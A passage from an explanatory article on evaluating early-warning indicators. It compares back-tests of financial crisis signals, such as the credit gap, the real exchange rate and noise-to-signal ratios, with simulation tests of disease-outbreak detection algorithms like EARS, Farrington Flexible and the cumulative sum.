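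| **Debt service ratio** | 0.91 | Close to 0.90 one quarter before, lower at each longer horizon, no better than chance at the end of the fifth year |
| **Property price gap** | 0.80 | Informative two to five years before, no better than chance shortly before |
| **GDP growth** | 0.75 | No better than chance at nearly every horizon |

Drehmann and Juselius conclude that the respectable five-year score for GDP growth was essentially an artefact of the wide window. The only exception was about two quarters before a crisis, when growth was unusually low.

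The property price gap, which measures how far prices are above their trend, fails the stability requirement. Prices typically peaked about two years before a crisis and were almost back to their trend when it began. A regulator who relied on this indicator would have seen the warning fade as the crisis approached, and might have concluded that the danger had passed.

The published study covered ten indicators in 26 countries and again found that the credit-to-GDP gap was the best indicator at longer horizons and the debt service ratio at shorter ones. If banks need a year to raise capital, a regulator should give more weight to the credit gap when deciding whether to require it. The debt service ratio performs best in the last year before a crisis, when there is still time for faster measures such as closer supervision. In *Aggregate debt servicing and the limit on private credit*, Drehmann,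 Juselius and Quincy (2024) later extended the ratio back to the 1920s for ten advanced economies and found that it still gave accurate warnings.

The profile doesn't replace the distribution of lead times. An AUC of 0.80 at every horizon could mean that the indicator stayed high for years before most crises, or that it was high before different crises at different horizons. Only the readings for individual crises show which happened. Each point on the draft's profiles also depends on at most 25 pre-crisis readings, so small differences between neighbouring quarters mean little.

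### Delay after onset

Epidemiologists usually measure detection delay, the time from the onset of an outbreak to the signal, instead of lead time. A system that signals on day 5 of an outbreak has a delay of five days. If cases peak on day 20, its lead time before the peak is 15 days.

Converting a detection delay into a lead time requires the dates of both the onset and the event. If an outbreak peaks on day 20 and a vaccination campaign takes seven days to organise, a signal is useful up to day 13, and the useful hit rate is the share of outbreaks detected at least seven days before the peak. For banking crises the conversion usually isn't possible, because economists can date the crisis but not when the country's banks became fragile, so they measure lead times.

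The activity monitoring operating characteristic (AMOC) curve plots the average detection delay against the false-alarm rate, with one point for each threshold. A lower curve is better because detection is faster at the same false-alarm rate. Jiang, Cooper and Neill (2009) describe how to construct one in *Generalized AMOC Curves For Evaluation and Improvement of Event Surveillance*. The analyst takes records from a period without outbreaks and counts the share of days on which the system's score exceeds the threshold. The analyst then adds the cases of a simulated outbreak to the same records, notes the first day of the outbreak on which the score exceeds the threshold, and averages the delay over many simulated outbreaks.

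If the system never detects an outbreak, its delay counts as the full length of the outbreak plus an optional penalty. Suppose a system detects eight out of ten 30-day outbreaks after an average of six days and misses the other two. The average delay is 6 days over the hits alone, 10.8 days with the misses counted at 30 days each, and 16.8 days with a further penalty of 30 days for each miss. The penalty works like the weight given to a miss in a loss function, and changing it can change how systems rank.

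Jiang and colleagues also mention a variant that measures the time between the alarm and the day doctors would probably have noticed the outbreak themselves. This is closer to what a health department gains from the system, since an alarm on day 5 helps little if doctors would have noticed the outbreak on day 6.

### Including the response in the score

The ordinary AMOC curve treats every alarm as the start of a new investigation. But staff may ignore a second alarm about a data error they have already found, or wait to see whether a high score lasts. Jiang and colleagues proposed a generalised curve (G-AMOC), which scores the system together with the rule staff use to decide when to investigate. It counts needless investigations instead of false alarms, and measures delay up to the day an investigation starts. For example, if staff investigate only after *k* days in a row above the threshold,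 the analyst replaces each day's score with the lowest score of the last *k* days and draws the curve as before.

They tested this on hospital records from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, adding 240 simulated outbreaks of influenza and 240 of cryptosporidium, a parasite that causes diarrhoea. One of the systems was SaTScan, a program that searches a map for clusters of cases. Although it waits for a second day of alarms, the two-day rule detected influenza outbreaks sooner than the one-day rule at every false-alarm rate they examined. For cryptosporidium, it was faster only at low false-alarm rates.

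Each rule can have its own threshold. Requiring two days above the threshold eliminates many isolated false alarms, so the health department can lower the threshold without adding to its investigations. The lower threshold may save more time than waiting for the second day adds. The choice of rule can also change how systems compare. A second program looked much slower than its rival under the one-day rule, but the gap narrowed under the two-day rule.

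An AMOC curve merges misses with late detections. Kleinman and Abrams (2006), in *Evaluating Outbreak-Detection Methods Using Simulations*, separated them by adding timeliness to the ROC curve as a third axis. They argued that a method with a perfect hit rate and no false alarms is useless if it detects outbreaks too late. Each threshold then gives a hit rate, a false-alarm rate and an average time to detection. The volume under the resulting surface summarises all three, as the AUC summarises the first two.

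Suppose the third axis measures timeliness, from 0 for detection only when the outbreak is over to 1 for detection on the first day. A system with an AUC of 0.90 and a timeliness of 0.5 at every threshold has a volume of 0.45. One with an AUC of 0.80 and a timeliness of 0.8 at every threshold has a volume of 0.64, so it ranks higher by volume despite its lower AUC. Like the AUC, the volume may come largely from thresholds that nobody would use.

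### Run length and the cumulative-sum rule

Statisticians who monitor a continuous stream of data usually describe false alarms by the average run length to a false alarm, which is the average time from the start of monitoring to the first alarm when nothing has changed. They weigh it against the expected delay, the average time from a real change to the alarm. A false alarm that lasts three weeks counts once in the run length but 21 times in a false-alarm rate calculated by days.

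The cumulative-sum rule shows why the two measures pull against each other. It adds up evidence of a change from day to day and resets to zero whenever the total would become negative:

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ), with an alarm when *S*ₜ reaches the threshold *H*.

Here *x*ₜ is the evidence from day *t*, which is positive if the data look more like an outbreak than like normal times. Suppose a health department records each day whether visits for fever exceed a fixed level. They exceed it on a quarter of days in normal times and on three quarters of days during an outbreak. The department adds 1 after a high day and subtracts 1 after a low day. If the total is zero both when monitoring starts and when the outbreak begins, the averages are as follows.

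| Threshold *H* | Days to a false alarm | Delay in days, strong outbreak | Delay in days, weak outbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2** | 20 | 3.1 | 6 |
| **3** | 72 | 5.0 | 12 |
| **4** | 232 | 7.0 | 20 |
| **5** | 716 | 9.0 | 30 |
| **6** | 2,172 | 11.0 | 42 |

In normal times low days are three times as common as high ones, so the total keeps falling back to zero and only a chance run of high days can raise it to the threshold. At the higher thresholds, each extra point makes the wait for a false alarm about three times as long. During a strong outbreak the total rises by half a point a day on average, so each extra point adds two days of delay. Raising the threshold from 3 to 5 reduces false alarms from about five a year to one every two years and delays detection by four more days. Whether the higher threshold is better depends on how many people the disease infects in four days.

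The average wait for a false alarm can be as misleading as the average lead time. With a threshold of 5, the average wait is almost two years, but the chance of a false alarm in the first year is still about 40%.

The expected delay also depends on the size of the change. The last column of the table shows an outbreak that raises the share of high days only to one half. At a threshold of 5, its average delay is 30 days, compared with 9 for the strong outbreak, although the run length to a false alarm is the same. Raising the threshold from 5 to 6 adds 12 days to the delay, compared with two for the strong outbreak. The department could detect weak outbreaks sooner by lowering the level that counts as a high day, but more normal days would then count as high, making false alarms more frequent.

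## Back-tests on past financial crises

A back-test scores an indicator on events that happened before the analyst chose the indicator. Most scores that economists report for crisis indicators come from back-tests, many of which follow the design that Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart published in 1998.

Edison describes a study that used monthly data from 1970 to 1995 for 20 countries: nine in Latin America, four in Asia, and seven others, including Sweden, Spain and Turkey. The researchers chose 15 indicators that theory linked to currency crises and that had monthly figures. Most were 12-month percentage changes, such as growth in exports or foreign reserves. The researchers identified 72 currency crises and used a 24-month warning window.

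They defined each threshold as a percentile of a country's own history, because a reading that is extreme in one country may be ordinary in another. For example, if the threshold for reserves is the lowest 10% of months, the indicator signals when a country's reserves are falling faster than in 90% of the months on record. In Edison's figures, that means a fall over a year of 22% in South Korea, 9% in Thailand and almost 50% in Mexico. The analyst applies the same percentile to every country, choosing the one that gives the lowest noise-to-signal ratio for all the countries together.

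Edison repeated the exercise, searching over thresholds that would produce signals in 10% to 20% of months. Most indicators ended up at 10%, the strictest setting. A wider search might well have led to even stricter thresholds, since the ratio tends to favour them. The 10% limit, which the analyst chose by convention, therefore worked much like a minimum hit rate.

The percentile also caps the hit rate when the analyst counts months. In Edison's example, a country has 300 months of data and four crises, with 96 pre-crisis months. An indicator that signals in 10% of months can signal only 30 times, so even if all 30 signals fall in pre-crisis months, its hit rate is 31%.

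### Results for currency crises

In the original study, the real exchange rate, which measures a currency's value after adjusting for differences in prices between countries, had the lowest noise-to-signal ratio. It signals when the currency is unusually strong compared with its trend. Imports, bank deposits, and the ratio of lending rates to deposit rates were no better than chance.

Reinhart and colleagues later extended the test to 25 countries. Berg and Pattillo (1999), economists at the International Monetary Fund, repeated it on 23 countries in *Are Currency Crises Predictable?*, using data up to April 1995. The table compares ten of the indicators. Broad money is cash plus most bank deposits.

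| Indicator | Noise-to-signal ratio, Reinhart and colleagues | Share of crises signalled, Reinhart and colleagues | Noise-to-signal ratio, Berg and Pattillo |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Real exchange rate** | 0.22 | 58% | 0.25 |
| **Stock prices** | 0.46 | 66% | 1.59 |
| **Exports** | 0.51 | 80% | 0.60 |
| **Broad money / reserves** | 0.51 | 75% | 0.39 |
| **Output** | 0.57 | 71% | 1.14 |
| **Foreign reserves** | 0.58 | 72% | 0.44 |
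| **Real interest rate** | 0.77 | 89% | 0.76 |
| **Imports** | 0.87 | 59% | 1.16 |
| **Lending rate / deposit rate** | 1.32 | 63% | 1.04 |
| **Bank deposits** | 1.32 | 43% | 1.63 |

The real exchange rate ranks first in both studies, and the ratios for exports, broad money and reserves are fairly close. But stock prices and output, which Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart listed among their five best indicators, perform worse than chance in Berg and Pattillo's sample. The two samples cover different countries, and Berg and Pattillo had stock prices for only 44 crises. An official relying on the original list still could not have known which of the five would work elsewhere.

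When Reinhart and colleagues added five countries to their sample, no indicator moved by more than two places in the ranking. They inferred that the indicators would probably rank similarly in countries outside the sample. This was a weak test, though, because four fifths of the countries were the same in both rankings.

The share of crises signalled means little on its own when the window is this long. An indicator that signalled at random in one month out of ten would warn of 92% of crises, more than any indicator in the table. Real indicators tend to signal for several months in a row, so the same number of signals covers fewer crises.

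The two kinds of hit rate are far apart for stock prices. Reinhart and colleagues report a threshold of 10% of months for this indicator. Together with their other figures, this implies that stock prices signalled in about 16% of pre-crisis months and 7% of quiet months. Stock prices signalled before 66% of the crises, but in only about four months of an average 24-month window.

The choice of score also changes the ranking. In Edison's larger sample of 28 countries, the real exchange rate ranked first by noise-to-signal ratio and 15th by share of crises signalled. The indicator gave many correct signals before some crises because the currency was overvalued for a long time, but it gave none before many others.

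### First signals and persistence

*Some Policy Issues Regarding an Early Warning System*, a companion paper, tabulates the average number of months between each indicator's first signal and the crisis.

Chance alone can produce a long average lead time. If a random indicator signalled before a crisis at all, its first signal would come about 17 months ahead on average.

Persistence is better evidence, because random signals would not become more persistent as a crisis approaches. The companion paper finds that signals from the more reliable indicators tend to do so. The inverse of the noise-to-signal ratio roughly measures the same thing. In Reinhart and colleagues' figures, the real exchange rate signals about 4.5 times as often in pre-crisis months as in quiet ones, and stock prices about twice as often.

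### Results for banking crises

Banking crises were harder to predict. The real exchange rate was again the best of the monthly indicators that Reinhart and colleagues tested, with a ratio of 0.35, but a banking crisis followed only 24% of its signals. For 11 of the 15 indicators, a signal raised the probability of a crisis by less than five percentage points. The terms of trade (the price of a country's exports relative to its imports) signalled before 92% of banking crises, but with a ratio of 1.01, its signals did not help predict them.

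Growth in domestic credit relative to GDP also did badly. Its ratio was 0.89, and it signalled before fewer than half of the crises. This is surprising, because the credit-to-GDP gap, which is built from a similar measure, became the main early-warning indicator at the Bank for International Settlements. At its usual threshold, the gap signals before at least two thirds of banking crises.

Part of the difference may come from how each study transformed the data. Reinhart and colleagues measured growth over the past 12 months, while the gap compares credit with its long-run trend. If lending rises quickly for four years and then levels off, the annual growth rate returns to normal within a year, but the gap stays high. The two studies also used different countries, periods and warning windows, so the transformation can't be assumed to explain the whole difference.

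Whether an indicator is measured for whole countries or individual banks can matter just as much. The gap between lending and deposit rates was one of the worst indicators of banking crises when Reinhart and colleagues measured it for whole countries, with a ratio of 1.48. They suggest that theory is ambiguous because bad loans could widen the gap before a crisis, but banks trying to keep depositors may raise deposit rates and narrow it. They also report results by Rojas-Suarez, who applied the same method to individual banks in Colombia, Mexico and Venezuela and found that the gap was the best indicator of trouble, with a ratio of 0.28. The worst was the ratio of capital to risk-weighted assets, a standard measure of a bank's safety, which signalled in only 7% of cases and had a ratio of 2.86.

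### Crisis dates and revised data

A back-test takes the dates of past crises as given, but analysts assign those dates afterwards and often disagree about them. For currency crises, the usual definition compares each month with the average and standard deviation of a country's whole record. A large crisis in 1990 raises both, so it can push a milder one in 1975 below the cut-off. Kaminsky and Reinhart dealt with the most extreme cases by treating months of very high inflation separately.

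Edison's attempt to reproduce the original study shows how uncertain crisis dates are. Edison used the same countries, years and data source, and chose the lower crisis cut-off to match the earlier list more closely, but found 70 crises instead of 72. The dates agreed for some countries and differed for others, with no obvious explanation.

The indicators' scores differed more between the original study and the replication than the number of crises did. Of the 14 indicators Edison compared, 13 signalled before at least half of the crises in the original results, but only seven did in the replication. Edison mentions several possible causes, including revisions to the statistics in the nearly two years between the two data sets and uncertainty about how the original study treated missing months and overlapping windows. Mexico's windows overlap, for example, because it had crises in February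 and December 1982. Any signal in the 14 months before the first crisis falls in both windows, so it can count as a warning of both.

The real exchange rate, exports, and broad money relative to reserves were the top three indicators in both versions. This suggests that back-tests are more reliable for identifying the best few indicators than for estimating how often they will be right.

Analysts can't date banking crises by calculating an index. Reinhart and colleagues point out that someone has to judge when distress among banks becomes a full crisis. If an analyst moves the start of a crisis from January 1994 to January 1995, signals from 1992 change from hits to false alarms and signals from 1994 become hits. An analyst who knows what the indicators showed might unintentionally choose a date that makes them look more accurate.

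Hindsight can also affect the indicator itself. The real exchange rate indicator, the best performer in all these studies, is a deviation from a trend. Suppose a currency's real value stays at 100 for ten years, then a crisis cuts it to 70, where it stays for another ten. A straight trend line through all 20 years slopes downwards and is at about 86 in the last year before the crisis, so the currency looks about 16% overvalued that year. An analyst working at the time, with only the first ten years of data, would have drawn a flat line at 100 and seen no overvaluation.

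Percentile thresholds have the same problem if the analyst calculates them from the full record, because nobody in 1980 knew which readings would be among the most extreme 10% by 1995.

Official figures can also be wrong when they first appear. *Assessing Financial Vulnerability*, the book in which Goldstein, Kaminsky and Reinhart published their results in 2000, gives examples from the Asian crisis of 1997. Thailand had made commitments in the forward exchange market, and South Korea had lent part of its reserves to commercial banks, so both countries had fewer usable reserves than they had published. A back-test on corrected figures would credit the indicator with a warning that was not available at the time.

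### Fitting the indicator to the events

Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart scored their thresholds on the same crises they had used to set them, which overstates how well the thresholds work. Sarlin and von Schweinitz find that thresholds chosen this way do worse on new data more often than not.

The signals method partly protects against overfitting because each indicator uses the same threshold percentile for every country. The analyst therefore fits a single number to dozens of crises, and Edison searched only between 10% and 20% for that number. Reinhart and colleagues tested how much the threshold mattered by making every indicator signal in an extra 5% of months. The share of currency-crisis indicators signalling in 1996 and early 1997 rose from 48% to 65% for South Korea but stayed at 22% for Argentina. A country's reading can thus depend heavily on which reasonable threshold the analyst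 chooses.

The choice of indicators is harder to protect against overfitting. Berg and Pattillo warn that crises are few and possible predictors are many, so a researcher who tries enough predictors will find some that appear to explain past crises only by chance.

Berg and Pattillo note that none of the models they tested, all from before the 1997 crisis, compared short-term foreign debt with a country's reserves, although many economists emphasised this measure afterwards. Edison added it in 2000 and found that growth in the ratio of short-term debt to reserves signalled before 11 of 12 crises, the highest share of any indicator, and had the second-best noise-to-signal ratio. But the data covered only nine of the 28 countries and began in 1986. The random indicator would also be expected to signal before 11 of 12 crises, so the case for this indicator depends on its low noise-to-signal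 ratio, which comes from a very small sample.

Reinhart and colleagues made a simpler case for using the level of the same ratio. They listed the mid-1997 ratios of ten countries and observed that all five with short-term debt above 100% of reserves (South Korea, Indonesia, Mexico, Argentina and Thailand) had suffered financial turmoil in recent years. However, Mexico's crisis had started in 1994, before the date of these ratios, and the attack on Argentina's currency had failed. A 100% threshold in mid-1997 would also have missed Malaysia (55%) and the Philippines (66%), two of the five Asian countries that were about to have crises.

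Indicators' scores aren't always comparable, because the indicators have data for different crises. A back-test ranks indicators fairly only when it tests them all on the same crises. In the original study, only three indicators had data for all 72 crises, and the ratio of lending to deposit rates had data for 33.

### Countries pooled as if they were alike

Analysts combine data from different countries because no single country has had enough crises to test an indicator. They defend this by arguing that percentile thresholds adjust for differences between countries, as they do for reserves in Thailand and Mexico.

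The drawback of this adjustment is that the indicator signals equally often in every country. If the threshold is the most extreme 10% of months, a country that has had no crises would get signals in 10% of months, just like a country that has had five, and all of its signals would be false.

The original study largely left out countries that had never had a crisis because, as Edison notes, a country usually has to have had at least one to be in such a sample. Edison thinks the resulting bias should be small in a large and varied sample. But it could greatly affect the false-alarm ratio. If Reinhart and colleagues had added 25 countries with equally long records and no crises, the number of stock-price signals would have doubled with no extra hits, and the share followed by a currency crisis would have fallen from 47.6% to about 24%. The published figure is therefore not a reliable guide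 for an official in a country that has never had a crisis.

Pooling also combines periods that may have little in common. Reinhart and colleagues found that the make-up of capital inflows did little to help predict currency crises, but they suspected that this was partly because so many of the crises happened in the 1970s, when governments regulated financial markets heavily and foreigners bought few shares or bonds. An indicator based on these flows could fail in the pooled record and still be useful today.

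The number of crises also overstates the amount of evidence. Edison counted 94 crises in 28 countries between 1970 and 1999, about a quarter of them from 1980 to 1984. If a common shock caused many of these, a back-test counts each one as a separate success for any indicator that happened to be extreme worldwide at the time, although together they amount to only one test.

Berg and Pattillo regard it as an open question whether crises are similar enough across countries and periods for past experience to carry over. Kaminsky (2000) argues that they are. After the Asian crisis, many people claimed that it was of a new kind that nobody could have forecast. Kaminsky compared it with earlier ones in a set of 102 financial crises in 20 countries and concluded that they had all struck economies already in distress.

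### Tests on data held back

The most direct way to check for overfitting is to set the thresholds on one period and score them on a later one. This leaves less data for setting the thresholds. Berg and Pattillo explain that someone working in April 1997 could use readings only up to April 1995, because it was too early to know whether a crisis would follow later readings within 24 months.

Reinhart and colleagues set their thresholds on data up to 1995 and applied them to the period from January 1996 to June 1997, just before the Asian crisis. They ranked 20 emerging economies by a weighted count of the indicators that had signalled, giving more weight to indicators with lower noise-to-signal ratios. Six of the 20 had a currency or banking crisis in 1997 or 1998.

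| Country with a crisis in 1997–98 | Rank out of 20 for risk of a currency crisis |
|---|---|
| **Czech Republic** | 2 |
| **Thailand** | 3 |
| **South Korea** | 4 |
| **Philippines** | 5 |
| **Malaysia** | 7 |
| **Indonesia** | 11 |

If we pair each of these six countries with each of the other 14, the crisis country has the higher score in 87% of the pairs, an AUC of 0.87. This is good evidence that the indicators contained information about which countries were vulnerable.

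This result is weaker evidence than it looks. The attack on the Czech currency came in May 1997, during the period that supplied the readings, so part of that country's score may reflect the crisis itself. Leaving out the Czech Republic lowers the AUC only slightly, to 0.86. A more serious problem is that Reinhart and colleagues added several indicators because press coverage of the Asian crisis had emphasised them. They therefore chose those indicators knowing the outcome, even though they held back the data when setting thresholds.

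The ranking also gives every crisis equal weight. Indonesia, the one country in the middle of the list, suffered most. Its economy shrank by 13.7% in 1998, and the World Bank estimated that rescuing its banks cost about 58% of GDP. Only 17% of the currency-crisis indicators had signalled there. Reinhart and colleagues suggest that the crisis may have spread from neighbouring countries, which indicators of Indonesia's own economy could not have shown.

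South Africa ranked first but isn't one of the six crisis countries. Greece and Colombia ranked sixth and eighth. Reinhart and colleagues point out that Greece later had an orderly devaluation and Colombia had a devaluation and serious banking trouble. Counting these two as crises would raise the AUC to 0.90. The effect is small here, but the decision about which countries to count came after the outcomes were known.

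The indicators did better than the credit ratings and interest rate spreads that investors were using. *Assessing Financial Vulnerability* reports that the main credit rating agencies made almost no downgrades in the worst-affected Asian countries in the 18 months before the crisis. Moody's gave Thailand the same rating in June 1997 as in January 1996. Interest rate spreads, which should widen when lenders become worried, were flat or falling for Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines. One explanation in the book is that lenders expected governments or international institutions to rescue the borrowers, in which case the spreads reflected the rescuers' financial strength.

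## Tests on simulated outbreaks

Epidemiologists who want to detect a bioterrorist attack have almost no past events to test their methods on, whereas economists can back-test indicators of currency crises on dozens. An accident at a Soviet weapons plant exposed people in Sverdlovsk to anthrax in 1979, and letters containing anthrax spores exposed a small number of people in Florida, New York and the District of Columbia in 2001. Neither event left data in the form that outbreak-detection systems use.

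In *Measuring Outbreak-Detection Performance By Using Controlled Feature Set Simulations*, Mandl, Reis and Cassa (2004) proposed adding artificial outbreaks to real daily counts, such as visits to an emergency room. The real counts provide the ordinary variation that makes outbreaks hard to see. The "controlled feature set" is the set of outbreak characteristics the analyst chooses, mainly size, shape and duration.

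### Adding an outbreak to real counts

The analyst first fits a model that predicts each day's count, then uses the typical size of its errors to choose which outbreak sizes to test. In an example from Mandl and colleagues, a hospital has 140 visits a day and the prediction errors have a standard deviation of 20. An outbreak that adds five visits a day would be indistinguishable from ordinary variation, while one that adds 40 should be fairly easy to see, so the analyst tests sizes from 0 to 40 in steps of five.

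The next choice is the shape of the simulated outbreak. The first two columns of the table show four shapes that Mandl and colleagues suggest for a five-day outbreak. The last two columns show when a detector that needs 10 or 15 visits above the expected count would signal if there were no other variation.

| Shape | Extra visits on each day | Signal at 10 extra visits | Signal at 15 extra visits |
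|---|---|---|---|
| **Flat** | 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 | Day 1 | Never |
| **Linear** | 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 | Day 2 | Day 3 |
| **Exponential** | 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 | Day 4 | Day 4 |
| **Levelling off** | 2, 4, 8, 12, 14 | Day 4 | Never |

Only the detector with the more sensitive threshold catches the flat outbreak. The threshold makes no difference for the exponential outbreak.

The analyst then adds the outbreak to the record many times. For example, five-day outbreaks could start on days 1, 11 and 21. After running the detector, the analyst removes them and adds outbreaks starting on days 2, 12 and 22. The gap between outbreaks has to be longer than the stretch of past data the detector uses, so that one outbreak doesn't affect the response to the next. Moving the dates also tests the detector on the same outbreak in busy and quiet seasons.

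To compare detectors fairly, the analyst runs each one on the record without artificial outbreaks and adjusts its threshold until all of them signal equally often. The analyst then counts how many artificial outbreaks each one detects and how quickly. In one experiment, Mandl and colleagues more than doubled a detector's hit rate, at the same false-alarm rate, by using the past week's data instead of the past day's.

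This design avoids several problems of back-tests. The analyst can simulate as many outbreaks as needed and knows when each one began. The test also includes outbreaks that would have gone unnoticed in real life and so would be missing from the historical record. For example, *Surveillance Strategy in Duck Flocks Vaccinated against Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza Virus* uses 5,000 simulated outbreaks to compare ways of monitoring ducks, then examines the undetected ones to see how large they became and how often infected ducks remained at the end of the production cycle.

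The scores are likely to be somewhat too good, though, because adding cases directly to the daily counts skips the steps at which a hospital may miscategorize a patient or send the record late. The method also treats the original record as free of outbreaks. Mandl and colleagues think the record almost certainly contains no outbreaks caused by terrorism, but it probably contains natural ones, and the method counts a correct signal of one as a false alarm.

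### Six algorithms on emergency-room data

In *A simulation study comparing aberration detection algorithms for syndromic surveillance*, Jackson, Baer and colleagues (2007) applied the method to records from nine emergency departments in Seattle and the surrounding King County. Their four daily series averaged 60 visits for respiratory illness, 35 for influenza-like illness, 10 for asthma, and 2 hospital admissions for pneumonia.

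They took five outbreak shapes from real epidemics, including the Sverdlovsk accident, an Ebola outbreak in Uganda and two measles outbreaks. They combined these with ten sizes, from 5 to 50 cases, and seven durations, from 1 to 32 days. This gave 310 outbreaks rather than 350, because the shape makes no difference when all the cases fall on one day. They started each outbreak on every second day of 2004 in each of the four series, for a total of 226,920 tests.

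Three of the six algorithms, C1, C2 and C3, compare the latest counts with a seven-day average. They are part of the Early Aberration Reporting System (EARS), which the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention developed. Two others use averages that give more weight to recent days, one more strongly than the other. The sixth is a regression model that predicts each day's count from three years of data, allowing for weekdays, months, holidays and the long-term trend.

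Jackson and colleagues set every algorithm to signal on one day in 100 before they added any outbreaks. They called this an alert rate instead of a false-alarm rate because some of the alerts may have been responses to real influenza. The table gives the hit rate, which is the share of outbreaks detected.

| Cases added | C1 | C2 | C3 | Weighted average, weaker emphasis | Weighted average, stronger emphasis | Regression |
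|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **5** | 10% | 12% | 10% | 10% | 12% | 16% |
| **10** | 16% | 19% | 15% | 20% | 23% | 30% |
| **20** | 27% | 32% | 29% | 35% | 38% | 48% |
| **30** | 39% | 46% | 43% | 48% | 53% | 63% |
| **40** | 47% | 54% | 50% | 56% | 62% | 72% |
| **50** | 53% | 59% | 54% | 63% | 68% | 77% |
| **All sizes** | 34% | 39% | 36% | 41% | 45% | 54% |

The regression was best at every outbreak size, possibly because all four series had strong weekday patterns and it was the only algorithm that allowed for them. But it still missed almost a quarter of the largest outbreaks. Its results also depended heavily on how many cases the series normally had. It detected 85% of outbreaks in the pneumonia series and 28% in the respiratory series, where the same number of extra cases is a much smaller relative increase.

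Jackson and colleagues calculated the median delay only over the outbreaks that an algorithm detected. In the two quieter series, the regression tended to signal on the first or second day. In the respiratory series, when they spread 25 cases over six days in a pattern with several peaks, the regression detected only 20% of the outbreaks, and the median first alert for those came on the third day. *Adaptive Sequential Surveillance of Infectious Diseases Under Limited Sampling Capacity* (2026), which also scores surveillance strategies on outbreaks with known starting dates, gives an undetected outbreak an infinite detection time, a rule that would make the median delay for these respiratory outbreaks infinite.

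A detector that signals at random on one day in 100 has a 28% chance of signalling at least once in 32 days, so some of the hits were luck. In the respiratory series, the regression detected 19% to 28% of the outbreaks that added five cases over 32 days, depending on their shape, which is no better than chance. When these outbreaks added 50 cases instead, it still detected only 31% to 37% of them, compared with 95% when all 50 cases arrived on the same day.

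Jackson and colleagues concluded that the algorithms were good mainly at detecting large, sudden surges, which an attentive doctor would also be most likely to notice. Health departments need the most help with slow or moderate increases, and none of the algorithms detected those reliably.

### Twenty-one algorithms at their usual settings

In *Evaluation and comparison of statistical methods for early temporal detection of outbreaks*, Bédubourg and Le Strat (2017) compared more algorithms but simulated the ordinary counts as well as the outbreaks. They generated weekly series from 42 combinations of trend, seasonal pattern, average count and variability. Each series covered 12 years and contained up to four past outbreaks, which could distort an algorithm's estimate of the normal weekly count. They then tested whether each algorithm detected another outbreak in the last 49 weeks.

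The 21 algorithms mostly ran with the settings their developers recommended, so their false-alarm rates ranged from 0.7% to 59.9% of weeks. The share of outbreaks detected in the first week ranged from 8.5% to 73.8%. The table shows six of the algorithms.

| Algorithm | False-alarm rate | Outbreaks detected | Detected in the first week | False-alarm ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Negative binomial regression** | 0.7% | 45% | 36% | 32% |
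| **Improved Farrington** | 1.0% | 43% | 34% | 42% |
| **EARS C3** | 7.4% | 54% | 8.5% | 75% |
| **Bayes 3** | 11.1% | 83% | 72% | 76% |
| **Cumulative sum with regression** | 44.2% | 84% | 74% | 90% |
| **OutbreakP** | 59.9% | 70% | 68% | 94% |

Some comparisons are clear despite the very different false-alarm rates. Bayes 3 detected more outbreaks than OutbreakP with less than a fifth of the false alarms. The cumulative-sum rule detected only one percentage point more of the outbreaks than Bayes 3, at four times the false-alarm rate.

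The first-week figures should also be compared with the false-alarm rate. OutbreakP signalled in 68% of the first weeks of outbreaks, but it also signalled in 60% of weeks without an outbreak. EARS C3 signalled in 8.5% of first weeks and 7.4% of weeks without an outbreak, so its early detections were mostly chance, probably because it adds up readings from three periods, which takes longer when each period is a week.

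Bédubourg and Le Strat judged that no algorithm was reliable enough for a large surveillance system. The strict ones missed most outbreaks, and the sensitive ones would raise more alarms than epidemiologists could check.

### The methods English and American agencies use

Noufaily, Morbey and colleagues (2019) tested four versions of EARS and two methods from Public Health England, then the national health agency, in *Comparison of Statistical Algorithms for Daily Syndromic Surveillance Aberration Detection*. The agency was already using one of its methods, RAMMIE, to monitor daily data. It used the other, Farrington Flexible, for weekly reports of infections. Farrington Flexible is the "improved Farrington" algorithm from the previous table.

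The researchers simulated 16 kinds of daily series to represent the more than 12,000 that the agency analysed every day. They included details such as the Monday peak in visits to family doctors and the effect of public holidays. They then added outbreaks of four sizes, lasting about three weeks on average.

Farrington Flexible had the lowest false-alarm rate, at 1.9% of days. RAMMIE's was 4.7%, and the EARS versions ranged from 3.1% to 18.8%. RAMMIE detected more outbreaks than Farrington Flexible, typically two or three days earlier. Once Farrington Flexible had detected an outbreak, it was more likely to keep signalling.

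RAMMIE may be faster partly because it raises more false alarms, as the researchers did not adjust the methods to signal equally often. If the average rates held for 12,000 series, Farrington Flexible would produce about 230 false alarms a day and RAMMIE about 560. Noufaily and colleagues also adapted Farrington Flexible to daily data by giving it seven-day totals, which slowed detection because they dilute a sudden rise.

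Noufaily and colleagues score timeliness as the share of an outbreak's duration that passes before the first signal, and they treat a missed outbreak as if the signal came at the end. They acknowledge that this penalty is high and suggest halving it, since an algorithm is unlikely to detect an outbreak for the first time after its peak.

Even in a simulation, whether an alarm is false depends on the target event. Three of the 16 kinds of simulated series also contained seasonal epidemics, which the researchers did not count as outbreaks. RAMMIE had an especially high false-alarm rate in the series that represented influenza-like illness. Noufaily and colleagues suggest that it may have been detecting the seasonal epidemic.

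### How much depends on the assumed outbreak

The overall hit rate in a simulated test is an average over outbreaks that the analyst chose. Jackson and colleagues report a 54% hit rate for the regression, with a confidence interval of 52% to 56%, but that interval applies only to their mix of outbreaks, in which every size was equally common. The hit rate would be about 23% if all outbreaks had 5 or 10 cases, and about 75% if all had 40 or 50. Running more simulations would narrow the interval but wouldn't show which mix is realistic.

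Averages can also hide the effect of an outbreak's shape. Averaged over all sizes and durations, the regression's hit rate varied only between 53% and 57% across shapes. But when Jackson and colleagues added outbreaks of 50 cases over eight days to the respiratory series, the regression detected between 33% and 63% of them, depending on the shape.

Assumptions about normal conditions affect the scores too. In the simulations by Bédubourg and Le Strat, a rising trend almost tripled the false-alarm rate. They did not simulate falling trends, which would make outbreaks harder to detect. *Individual and population level uncertainty interact to determine the performance*, another simulation study, finds that detection also depends on the accuracy of the diagnostic test. If a health department adopts a new test and leaves its alarm threshold unchanged, detection may get worse.

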